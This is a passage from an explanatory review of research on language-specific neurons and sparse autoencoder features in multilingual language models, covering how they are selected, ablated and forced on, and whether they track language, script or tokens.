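English has by far the most training data in both models but the fewest language-specific neurons. In BLOOM, Indonesian has the least data of any language tested and the most language-specific neurons. Tang and colleagues speculate that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. If the model developed most of its general processing on English text, the neurons that English relies on would also be active in other languages, and LAPE would not count them as English-specific. Zhao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion with PLND. They find that English neurons overlap little with those of other languages and infer that English has the most specific neurons, though overlap is only indirect evidence of how many there are.

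The LLaMA-2 counts add up to 34,527, so the average selected neuron belongs to one and a half languages. About 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlap, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters the two languages share. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) reports larger overlaps in a LAPE survey of 21 languages. Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, about three-quarters of each language's total, and Dutch and Afrikaans share 250. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* also reports shared neurons for Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, which are unrelated but all rare in training data. These neurons might respond to unfamiliar text in general.

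Kojima and colleagues found much less sharing. No two languages had more than 5% of their neurons in common. In XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, Chinese and Japanese had 2,000 neurons each and shared only 27, compared with about 18 expected by chance. Their score, average precision, must be part of the reason. If a neuron is equally active on Chinese and Japanese, about half the texts that activate it most are Japanese. Its average precision for Chinese is therefore only about 0.5, and any neuron that responds to Chinese alone ranks above it. Under LAPE, the same neuron can have an entropy as low as ln 2, or 0.69, which is still far below the maximum.

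### Where in the model are they?

Tang and colleagues report that language-specific neurons cluster in the early and late layers of LLaMA-2 70B. The second of its 80 layers has about 7,000, counting a neuron once for each language it belongs to. Layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, while each of the last four has more than 1,000. They also measured how similar the model's representations of a sentence and its translation were in each layer. Similarity rose quickly, peaked, and then fell, roughly the opposite of the pattern in the neuron counts. This fits the three-stage account, in which a model maps every language into a common space and then back out.

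Kojima and colleagues likewise found most language-specific neurons in the first and last few layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found the same pattern with an adapted version of their method, which ranks neurons by how strongly their activations correlate with a language.

Gurgurov and colleagues found a different pattern using web text from the CulturaX corpus. The neurons that LAPE selected in Llama-3.1-8B were concentrated in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with a peak at 27 and 28 and few before layer 16. In Mistral Nemo and two Aya Expanse models, the selected neurons were also skewed toward the deeper layers. The new corpus and the longer list of languages are probably not the cause, because Mondal and colleagues found nearly the same profile when they applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B with Wikipedia text and the original seven languages. Over 90% of the neurons they found are in the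 upper half of the model, and the peak is again at layers 27 and 28.

So the difference seems to come from the models. In Tang and colleagues' table, BLOOM has 10 language-specific neurons in its first ten layers and more than 3,000 in its last two, so it doesn't fit the contrast that Gurgurov and colleagues draw between their results and earlier work on LLaMA-2 and BLOOM. Vocabulary size is one possible explanation. LLaMA-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, compared with about 128,000 for Llama 3.1 and 250,000 for BLOOM, so LLaMA-2 splits non-English words into more fragments, and its early layers may need extra neurons to put them back together.

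This explanation is incomplete, because Kojima and colleagues found language-specific neurons in the first layers of smaller BLOOM models. They used a different score and a broader definition of a neuron. They count 1,359,872 neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, whereas Tang and colleagues count about 352,000. Including the outputs of every weight matrix in the attention and MLP blocks gives the larger figure. Zhao and colleagues found another pattern using PLND. In Mistral 7B, the number of language-specific units in the attention blocks falls in the middle layers, while the number in the MLP blocks stays about the same across layers.

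### Language features in sparse autoencoders

All these methods score whole neurons, so a polysemantic neuron gets one score for all the things it responds to. To get around this, some researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, or features, chosen from a very large stock. Given an activation vector x, such as the residual stream at one layer, it computes

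f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x while few features are active. The original method enforces this sparsity with a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of f. TopK autoencoders instead keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. EleutherAI's TopK autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B have about 131,000 features per layer, of which at most 32 can be active on any token.

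The autoencoder learns nothing about languages as such, so researchers still need a score to find language features. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a simple difference, which they call monolinguality:

monolinguality for language L = mean activation in L − average of the mean activations in the other languages

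The researchers computed the score from 100 sentences in each of ten languages. They used FLORES-200, which contains translations of the same sentences, so a feature could not score well merely because the Thai texts were about Thailand. In each layer of the models they tested, including Gemma 2 2B, most languages had one feature that scored far higher than the rest. The features were not always exclusive to one language. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish.

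Because the score is a difference, it favors features with large activations. A feature that averages 50 in Spanish and 40 elsewhere scores 10, while one that averages 5 in Spanish and 0 elsewhere scores only 5, although it is far more selective. Deng and colleagues show in detail a Chinese feature that is strongly active in Chinese and almost inactive in the other nine languages, so this problem may be rare among the highest-scoring features, but the score does not prevent it.

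Deng and colleagues also tested whether their features respond only to individual words. They had GPT-4o write sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish features more when they followed Spanish text than when they appeared alone, and activated the features for their own languages less. Both effects were larger in deeper layers. The features therefore respond partly to the preceding text.

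In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) adapted LAPE from neurons to sparse autoencoder features. Their method, SAE-LAPE, computes the same activation probabilities and entropy but uses different selection rules. A feature must be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language. It counts as specific to that language only if its activation probability in every other language is less than half as high. In Llama 3.2 1B, with 15 languages, 540 of about two million features qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages were distributed similarly, while those shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

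The 10% rule shows how unusual these features are. Training pushes an autoencoder toward features that are rarely active, but a feature for French should be active on nearly all French text. Autoencoders still learn some frequently active features, but this pressure could lead them to split one language signal into several narrower features. Two of the English features in the last layer look like the result of such a split. When Andrylie and colleagues had a language model describe what activates them, it associated one with conversation and storytelling and the other with dates, numbers and names in formal writing.

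### Why do the methods disagree?

Suppose we are looking for French neurons in a model and find four kinds of neuron. The table shows which kinds each method would tend to select.

| Neuron's behavior | LAPE | Average precision | PLND | 90p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires strongly on nearly all French tokens and few others | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fires strongly on nearly all tokens in every language | no | no | yes | yes |
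| Fires on nearly all tokens except French ones | no | yes | no | no |
| Always above zero, but much higher in French | no | yes | yes | yes |

Only the first kind is uncontroversial. Mondal and colleagues found that LAPE and 90p select largely different neurons, which is less surprising given that 90p can select neurons that are highly active in every language.

The last two rows are the subject of *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), which argues that LAPE discards too much information by recording only whether an activation is above zero. Its alternative records the full distribution of a neuron's activations in each language and measures how much each pair of distributions overlaps, from 0 (no values in common) to 1 (identical). It then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between languages in different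 groups is as small as possible. If this overlap is among the lowest 1%, the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the smaller group, which may contain one language or several.

In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and the overlap method selected 2,972 for single languages, but only 989 were in both sets. Ablating these shared neurons had the most selective effects, so agreement between methods may be a better guide than either score alone.

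The two methods differ most on English and Chinese. LAPE assigned 61 neurons to English, and the overlap method assigned 188. Those 188 have an average activation of 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on other languages, so many of them seem to be neurons that are inactive on English. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 that were active on all non-English text. In a model trained mostly on English, marking text as non-English may be more useful than marking it as English. If so, LAPE's low English counts would be partly due to its inability to detect neurons that do this. LAPE assigned 715 neurons to Chinese, while the overlap method assigned 27 to Chinese alone and 232 to a joint Chinese–Japanese group.

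LAPE's results also depend on which part of a neuron's activation it measures. In the gated MLP blocks of Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, and LAPE uses only one of them. The product determines the neuron's contribution to the residual stream, but it is positive about half the time in every language, so its sign reveals almost nothing about which languages the neuron is specific to. Selecting neurons by the sign of the product instead reduced LAPE's selectivity (average damage to the target languages divided by average damage to the others) from 22.8 to 4.5.

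Even with the same method and model, the results depend on which languages are included. The neuron in the worked example has a LAPE score of 0.40. Adding a fifth language in which it fires on 55% of tokens raises the score to 0.91, though the neuron itself has not changed. Similarly, three-quarters of the Swedish neurons that Gurgurov and colleagues found are also Danish neurons, so most of them would have looked specific to Swedish if the survey had left out Danish. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that LAPE depends on the languages being compared and cannot be used on a single language.

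The fixed quota also means that selecting more neurons for one language leaves less room for the others. Gurgurov and colleagues found 1,492 neurons for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B. One percent of that model's neurons is about 4,590, so the Tibetan ones would fill nearly a third of the quota. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* uses a 5% cutoff, which would allow five times as many neurons, but the additional ones would by definition have higher entropy.

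A large number of neurons specific to a language does not mean that the model is good at that language, either. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied LAPE to ParsBERT, a model built for Persian, and found that Japanese neurons dominated almost every layer, while English, French, German and Turkish had few or none. The paper concludes that many of ParsBERT's neurons specialize in Japanese. It seems more likely that Japanese text produces unusual activity because its characters were rare in the model's training data. The same could be true of Tibetan in Llama. In Gurgurov and colleagues' survey, languages with non-Latin scripts generally had more neurons and shared few of them with Latin-script languages, so LAPE may be detecting writing systems as much as languages. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) investigates this possibility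 using LAPE scores for both neurons and autoencoder features.

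## What breaks when language-specific components are switched off or forced on?

A neuron can respond to a language without the model needing it, so researchers also ablate these neurons and measure what gets worse. The first large ablation experiments date from 2024, and at the time they looked like strong evidence for specialized neurons.

### The first large ablations

Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons that LAPE had assigned to each language in LLaMA-2 70B, one language at a time. The model then answered open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

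| Language tested | None off | Random off | Chinese off | French off | Spanish off | Vietnamese off | Indonesian off | Japanese off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.69 | 3.51 | 3.93 | 3.67 | 3.21 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 3.56 | 2.50 | 2.57 | 3.19 | 3.10 | 3.69 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.96 | 2.29 | 2.01 | 2.49 | 2.67 | 3.07 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 3.21 | 3.49 |
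| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 3.56 | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.59 | 2.84 | 3.37 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 2.31 | 2.76 | 2.56 | 2.74 | 2.80 | 1.84 |

Ablating a language's own neurons gave that language its lowest score. Chinese, for example, fell from 4.30 to 2.46. Ablating random neurons changed scores by at most 0.26, so the larger drops are not just noise.

But the damage also spread to other languages. Without the French neurons, Spanish fell from 3.51 to 2.29. Without the Spanish neurons, French fell to 2.57, almost as low as without its own. French and Spanish are closely related, but the damage reached more distant languages too. Ablating the Vietnamese neurons lowered Spanish by 1.02 points and Vietnamese by only 0.96. Averaged over the table, a language's score fell by 1.39 points when its own neurons were off and by 0.63 points when another language's were.

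The effects were more selective when measured by perplexity. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues found that the ablations mainly raised perplexity in the target language and had negligible effects on the others. The smaller model may behave differently, but the tests also differ. A perplexity test always supplies the correct preceding text, whereas a model writing its own answer continues from any mistakes it makes, so small errors can build up.

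When asked in Simplified Chinese to describe reaching the summit of Mount Everest, the model without its Chinese neurons still gave a relevant description, but it mixed Traditional Chinese characters with English sentences. This answer suggests that the neurons help control the language and script of the output rather than its content.

Zhao and colleagues reported a more drastic result. They removed the units that PLND had selected, about 0.13% of the total, from two chat models, then had the models write summaries in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The average score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell from 26.6 to 0.37 for Vicuna and from 25.8 to 0.21 for Mistral. When they removed an equal number of random units instead, the scores were 26.7 and 25.7.

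That control shows that the units matter, but not that they are specific to a language. PLND selects units with large effects, so switching them off should do more damage than switching off a random set, even if every language uses them. A test of specificity has to compare effects across languages, which the summarization test did not do.

Zhao and colleagues reported English scores when they removed units from only some layers. On a reading test, removing the selected units from Vicuna's first layers lowered scores by 0.5 points in English and 7.9 in the other languages. Removing units from its middle layers lowered them by 15.9 points in English and 15.3 in the other languages. The researchers take this as evidence that the model works in English in its middle layers. It could also mean that PLND, their selection method, picked general-purpose units there, since its formula doesn't compare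 languages. The result is also less clear in Mistral, where the middle-layer losses were 3.9 points in English and 8.7 in the other languages.

A further test removed only last-layer units that English did not also use. Scores for non-English summaries then fell by just 1.1 points in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral. Most of the original collapse must therefore have come from removing units in earlier layers, removing units that the languages share, or removing all of these units at once.

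### CRANE and the test of necessity

Le and Li argue that a neuron should count as language-specific only if removing it hurts that language more than others. Their method, CRANE, has three stages:

1. It traces the output back to the neurons. Relevance propagation starts from the model's output score for a text and works backward, dividing the score at each layer among the components that produced it so that the total stays the same. Each neuron ends up with one relevance value per text.
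2. It selects neurons by the kurtosis of these values, which is the average of (relevance − mean relevance)⁴ divided by (standard deviation)⁴. It normalizes the results within each layer and keeps the neurons above a threshold for the target language.
3. It sets the selected neurons to zero and tests the model in every language.

Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, while a neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the others has a kurtosis of 98. But the formula subtracts the mean, so making the same large contribution to every Vietnamese text doesn't raise a neuron's kurtosis. CRANE therefore favors neurons that matter a lot on a few texts, and it could miss a context neuron that matters moderately on all of them. Le and Li use kurtosis only to find candidates and rely on the ablation to establish necessity.

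They summarize each ablation with a score called LangSpec-F1:

precision = drop in target language / (drop in target language + largest drop in another language)

recall = drop in target language / original score in target language

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An improvement counts as a drop of zero. When Le and Li masked the Vietnamese neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, the case described earlier, accuracy on Belebele, the Vietnamese reading test, fell by 0.3722 − 0.2233 = 0.1489. The largest drop elsewhere was 0.4579 − 0.3517 = 0.1062, on MMLU, an English test of general knowledge. Precision is therefore 0.1489 / (0.1489 + 0.1062) = 0.58 and recall is 0.1489 / 0.3722 = 0.40. These give a LangSpec-F1 of 0.47, the highest score in their multiple-choice tests.

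| Neurons set to zero | English accuracy | Chinese accuracy | Vietnamese accuracy | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% | – |
| CRANE, English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% | 0.47 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 0.08 |
| Random, control for Vietnamese | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% | 0.06 |
| Random, control for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% | 0.15 |

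All three tests offer four answers per question, so guessing gives 25%. Masking the Vietnamese neurons eliminated the model's above-chance accuracy in Vietnamese, along with about two-thirds of it in Chinese and half of it in English. It lowered English accuracy by 10.6 points, almost as much as masking the English neurons did (11.0 points). The two sets may overlap heavily, or both may contain neurons that serve all three languages.

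CRANE did not find neurons that are particularly important for Chinese. Masking its Chinese neurons lowered Chinese accuracy by 1.6 points and Vietnamese accuracy by 3.8, while masking random neurons lowered Chinese accuracy by 3.1. These differences are too small to show that random selection is better. LAPE did no better than CRANE, scoring 0.00 for English and Vietnamese and 0.03 for Chinese, and masking its neurons harmed their own languages less than masking random ones did.

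The Vietnamese neurons looked more specific when Le and Li masked the same set in LLaMA-2 7B Chat, a version of the model further trained for conversation. Vietnamese accuracy fell from 40.7% to 28.7%, but English accuracy only from 47.2% to 44.3%. On open-ended questions, the Vietnamese score dropped from 7.0 to 4.9 out of 10 and the Chinese score from 6.8 to 5.5, while the English score hardly changed. However, masking the English neurons hurt Vietnamese answers more than English ones, and the chat tests had no control in which randomly chosen neurons were masked.

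### Zero does not always mean off

LAPE's poor results in this test could mean that the model doesn't need LAPE's neurons, or that setting them to zero is a poor way to remove them. Mondal and colleagues compared several replacement values, each based on a neuron's activations on Wikipedia text in its own language. They first fine-tuned the models on English examples of two tasks. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. The table gives results for LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, measured by accuracy for XNLI and the percentage of exactly correct answers for XQuAD.

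| Task and language | No change | Zero | 10th percentile | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 74.4 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 74.9 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 70.4 | 69.3 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 32 | 10 | 40 | 31 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 23 | 37 | 40 | 36 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 33 | 33 | 10 | 3 |

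Setting the neurons to zero raised perplexity substantially but lowered XNLI scores by at most 1.5 points. Mondal and colleagues conclude that higher perplexity doesn't translate into worse task performance, and that setting a neuron to zero may not truly switch it off. The XNLI results support the first conclusion, but the XQuAD results for LAPE neurons don't, because zeroing those neurons lowered scores by 9 to 23 points. XQuAD scores in Llama barely changed, however, when the researchers chose which neurons to zero using 90p, their own selection measure.

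Setting neurons to their 10th-percentile activation often did more harm than setting them to zero, though not for Hindi. The harm was most extreme with the 90p neurons in Mistral Nemo, where the 10th-percentile setting left no exactly correct XQuAD answers in any of the three languages and cut Vietnamese XNLI accuracy from 80.5% to 40.7%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

A neuron with an activation of zero is "off" in the sense that it adds nothing to the residual stream. But zero may not be its usual activation when its language is absent. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use smooth alternatives to ReLU, which give a slightly negative output for most negative inputs. A hypothetical example with four French neurons shows how much this matters.

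| Average on French text | Average on other text | Effect of setting the neuron to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | Removes the French signal and nothing else |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | Also removes a constant that later layers may rely on in every language |
| 1.0 | −0.2 | Weakens the signal in French text but moves other text slightly toward French |
| 0 | 0.7 | Leaves French text alone and makes other text look French |

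*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* shows that setting a language's neurons to zero can push a model toward that language. The researchers gave three small models incomplete Indonesian statements of fact to finish, for example by naming the country whose capital is Dublin. They then changed the neurons that LAPE had assigned to another language and checked whether the answer in that language became more likely relative to the Indonesian one. Setting the English neurons to zero shifted the models toward English on 84% of the prompts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 99% in a SeaLLMs model and 100% in Gemma 2 2B. When the neurons were set to their 10th-percentile value instead, these shares fell to 34%, 5% and 10%.

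Setting neurons to their 10th-percentile value therefore suppresses a language better, but it isn't neutral either. In Mondal and colleagues' data, the average 10th percentile for Vietnamese in Llama 3.1 is −0.67. The model's activation function, SiLU, can't output less than −0.28, so this figure apparently describes the neuron before the function is applied. An input of zero silences a neuron completely, whereas an input of −0.67 gives an output of −0.23. Holding thousands of neurons at that value on every token could damage the model regardless of what those neurons normally do.

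For testing a neuron's language signal, its average activation on text in other languages is a better "off" value than zero. Quirke and colleagues used this average for their German neuron, but almost all the larger ablation studies used zero and may therefore have underestimated the importance of some neurons and misjudged the direction of their effect.

### Forcing a language on

Researchers can test whether neurons are sufficient to change a model's output by forcing them on. Kojima and colleagues fixed 2,000 neurons at the median values they have on text in the target language, then had each model generate 100 passages from only a start-of-text marker. In XGLM-564M, the share of passages in German rose from 0% to 95%. Averaged over six languages, the share in the target language rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM-564M and from 12% to 93% in BLOOM-1.7B, but only from 15% to 36% in LLaMA-2 7B.

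Half of these neurons are unusually active in the target language and half are unusually inactive. Forcing only the active half produced Chinese in 1% of BLOOM's passages, while forcing only the inactive half produced it in 89%. In this case the model seems to rely mainly on neurons that LAPE would miss. Forcing more neurons helps up to a limit of 1,000 to 10,000, beyond which the text gets worse and eventually becomes incoherent.

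Forcing on a language's neurons can also make a model switch languages without doing what the prompt asks. Kojima and colleagues asked models to translate English sentences "into a target language" without naming one. Forcing on LLaMA-2 7B's German neurons raised its share of German answers from 0% to 66% and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 2.6 to 17.7. XGLM also produced more German, but it tended to write the word "Deutsch" instead of a translation, and its BLEU score stayed at zero.

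When the prompt asked for German, LLaMA-2 7B already answered in German 96% of the time. Forcing the German neurons on, by setting them to their usual German values, raised this to 99% but lowered the BLEU score from 32.8 to 24.4. The neurons probably encode information that changes from token to token as well as the choice of language, and a fixed value erases that information. If they encoded only the choice of language, fixing their values should have done little harm.

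Gurgurov and colleagues tried to preserve the information in a neuron's current value by adding the neuron's average activation in the target language to that value instead of replacing it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages, and tried to make it answer in each of the others. They turned off the question language's neurons and turned on the target language's. Adding succeeded 55% of the time and replacing 43%. When they turned on the target neurons without turning the others off, adding succeeded 43% of the time and replacing 33%. It was easier to force the model into languages with more training data.

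Turning languages off one after another showed the order in which the model falls back on other languages. When Gurgurov and colleagues removed the English neurons, the model answered some English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. When they also removed the French neurons, most of the replacement answers were in Russian. Removing the Spanish, Italian and Portuguese neurons as well led to more answers in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Some answers in English, Spanish and French persisted throughout, so the model must be able to produce those languages without the removed neurons.

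### Can these neurons make a model better at a language?

If a model does poorly in a language because its neurons for that language are too weak, strengthening them should help. Tang and colleagues found some support for this in LLaMA-2 70B, which often answers in English when asked a question in another language. Raising the Indonesian neurons to their average values increased the share of Indonesian questions it answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%. Quality scores rose in five of the six languages tested, but mostly by no more than the 0.26 points that random ablation had moved them. Only Spanish clearly improved, from 3.51 to 4.02.

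Mondal and colleagues found no consistent benefit on XNLI or XQuAD. Setting LAPE neurons to their mean raised exactly correct answers in Hindi from 38% to 40% but cut them in Chinese from 56% to 10%. A score that gives credit for partly correct answers fell less sharply in Chinese, from 77.5 to 62.8, so the model often found roughly the right words but not the exact answer.

Gurgurov and colleagues did report gains of up to 10–20% for some language pairs, but no effect for many others. They attribute the difference to their wider range of languages, to adding activation instead of replacing it, and to testing models without first fine-tuning them on the task. Some of the gains don't look language-specific, though, since activating almost any language's neurons improved results in Hindi and Urdu.

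*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* tested six models on regional knowledge and common sense while amplifying one language's neurons. It fixed those neurons at the highest average value they had reached on any sentence in that language. Amplifying the neurons of the test's own language changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, depending on the model and the test. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points on one common-sense test and by 1 to 6 on the other.

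Language neurons can also be trained. Mondal and colleagues used LoRA, which learns small additions to the weights and keeps the original weights fixed, and restricted the additions in the MLP blocks to language neurons. Training on English XNLI examples left Vietnamese accuracy at 80.1 or 80.2%, whether they trained the English neurons, the Vietnamese neurons or both. Training ten random neurons per layer gave 80.1%. They also trained the attention layers in every version. That may have been enough to learn the task, which would have hidden any benefit from training the language neurons.

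Zhao and colleagues had more success when they trained the units that PLND had selected in Mistral 7B on only 400 Wikipedia documents per language. Average scores on four tasks rose from 32.7 to 34.9 in Vietnamese and from 25.6 to 28.5 in Thai, while training random units gave no improvement. The two studies are compatible, because Mondal and colleagues tried to transfer a skill from English examples, while Zhao and colleagues gave the model new text in the target language. But English improved by 3.5 points, more than any of the four low-resource languages, even though the training used no English documents. That gain is hard to explain if the trained units are specific to languages such as Vietnamese or Thai.

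### Removing autoencoder features

Ablating a polysemantic neuron can cause damage that has nothing to do with language. Deng and colleagues instead removed the two sparse autoencoder features that scored highest for each language. If d is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and x is the residual stream, the ablated stream is

x′ = x − (d · x) d

Ablating a feature removes everything that lies along its direction and leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged. Ablating two language-specific features raised the loss much more on text in their own language than on other text, although the size of the effect varied greatly between layers.

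The method is still not perfectly selective. When features share space, as in the toy model with five features in two dimensions, removing one direction also lowers the readout of a neighboring feature by about 10%. In the layers where French and Spanish share a feature, ablating it also affected Spanish.

In some layers, ablating both French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of their separate effects. On Spanish and Japanese, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. Deng and colleagues call the French features synergistic. This result would occur if each feature could compensate when the other was ablated.

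Features whose effects merely add could also produce this apparent synergy. As in the German neuron example, two effects that add exactly in logits can together raise the loss by far more than the sum of their separate increases. Spanish and Japanese may not show this pattern only because the features have little effect on them. Measuring the effects in logits would show whether the synergy is real.

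Deng and colleagues also used the features to gate steering vectors. A steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations in two languages, and adding it to the residual stream pushes the model from one language toward the other. Researchers normally add it at every token. Deng and colleagues added it only at tokens where the features for the unwanted language were active, and in three layers instead of one. They then asked three models to continue texts in a different language. In 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, gated steering made the model switch languages more often than ordinary steering did, and in 25 it did less damage to predictions in other languages. The features are therefore good detectors of a language, but the researchers built this gate themselves, so the result is not evidence that the model uses the features in the same way.

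### What perplexity, output language and accuracy can show

Perplexity can rise sharply while a model's understanding stays intact. Suppose an ablation makes a model give half its probability to English words at every point in a Vietnamese text, without changing the relative odds among Vietnamese words. The loss rises by ln 2 (0.69 nats) and the perplexity doubles. Yet a test that compares only the probabilities of the answers A, B, C and D could give the same result as before. This may be why zeroing LAPE neurons raised perplexity but did not hurt performance on XNLI, where the model only has to choose one of three labels. A rise in perplexity in only one language shows that the neurons help predict text in that language, perhaps just by making its common words more likely.

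Task accuracy is better evidence of whether the model can still use the language, provided that researchers also ablate random neurons and test other languages. But accuracy can't fall much below chance, which makes it hard to compare drops between languages that start with different accuracies.

A change in output language shows that the neurons can influence which language the model writes in, but not that the model needs them or that its output will make sense. How much they influence it depends on the prompt. The table gives the share of LLaMA-2 7B's translations that were in German under three of Kojima and colleagues' prompts.

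| Language named in the prompt | Normal | German neurons forced on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 66% |
| German | 96% | 99% |
| Japanese | 0% | 2% |

The percentages are consistent with either a gate or an additive signal. The German neurons have a large effect only when the prompt leaves the language open, as would happen with a gate. But forcing the neurons on could instead add the same amount to the logits of German words under every prompt. That amount could be enough to switch the output to German when the prompt leaves the language open, but far too little to override a clear request for Japanese. When the prompt already asks for German, there is almost no room for an increase. Only the logits under each prompt could separate the two explanations.

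## Do these components respond to the language, the script or the subject matter?

Hindi text differs from English text in vocabulary, grammar and script. It is written in Devanagari, so it shares almost no tokens with English. The subject matter may differ too, since Hindi Wikipedia probably devotes more of its articles to India. A neuron that responds to any one of these differences will look like a Hindi neuron. Ablation can't show which difference the neuron responds to, because removing a neuron that only detects Devanagari would still harm Hindi predictions but not English ones.

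LAPE is especially likely to confuse language with script when only one of the tested languages uses a given script. The results for the Persian model ParsBERT in *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* fit this pattern. LAPE found no language-specific neurons for English, French, German or Turkish, which all use the Latin alphabet. It did find some for Japanese, Arabic, Hindi and Russian, each the only tested language with its script. A neuron that fires on Latin letters would fire about equally in four languages, so its entropy would be about ln 4, or 1.39, which is probably too high for LAPE to select it. A neuron that fires only on Cyrillic letters would have an entropy near zero, so LAPE would classify it as specific to Russian.

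### The same sentences in Latin letters

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, changed the script of a text while keeping its words. They took translations of the same sentences in 11 languages from FLORES+, an extension of FLORES-200, and used an automatic tool to romanize (convert to Latin letters) the nine languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. The Hindi word for "river", for example, becomes "nadī", or "nadi" in a second version without diacritics.

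They then selected language-specific units separately on the native text and on each of the two romanized versions. The units were neurons, chosen with LAPE, or autoencoder features, chosen with SAE-LAPE. The models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

They compared sets of units using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If native-script and romanized Hindi each yield 100 neurons and share 20 of them, there are 180 distinct neurons in total, and the overlap is 20/180, or about 0.11.

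| Comparison | Approximate overlap | Units in common if each set has 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Native and romanized text, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.11 | 20 |
| Native and romanized text, Llama-3-8B | 0.25 | 40 |
| Normal and shuffled word order | 0.60 | 75 |

The overlap between the units for native and romanized text was typically below 0.3, except in Spanish, which already uses the Latin alphabet. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap for neurons rose to about 0.3 around layer 9 and then fell, while the overlap for autoencoder features stayed low in every layer. Two random sets of neurons would share almost none, so some units are shared between scripts, but most aren't. Verma and colleagues conclude that these units are tied mainly to the written form of a language.

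The units seem to respond to something more specific than script. Both romanized versions use Latin letters, but their units overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the units for the native script. A neuron that detected only the Latin alphabet would respond the same way to "nadī" and "nadi". Diacritics change how a model splits words into tokens, so many of the units probably depend on particular tokens.

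Romanized text also shared almost no units with English. Verma and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents romanized text separately from both English and the native script. But LAPE could produce this result by itself. All 11 languages in the romanized runs were in Latin letters, so a neuron for Latin letters would fire in all of them and LAPE would exclude it. English and romanized Hindi could share many such neurons, and none would appear in the comparison.

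Another possible explanation is that the models can't read the romanized text. A neuron for Hindi wouldn't be expected to fire on text that the model doesn't recognize as Hindi. Verma and colleagues checked this by having the models translate into English and scoring the results with BERTScore, which measures how close a translation is in meaning to a reference. For the nine non-Latin languages, Llama-3.2-1B averages 0.55 on native text but only 0.16 on romanized text, while Llama-3-8B averages 0.70 and 0.33. The larger model's romanized score and overlap are both about twice the smaller model's, so poor comprehension may explain part of the separation.

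It can't explain everything, though. Llama-3-8B scores 0.67 on romanized Russian, close to its 0.75 on Cyrillic, and Verma and colleagues report that the units stay largely separate there too. Japanese is much weaker evidence, since romanization lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.14.

### One language with two scripts

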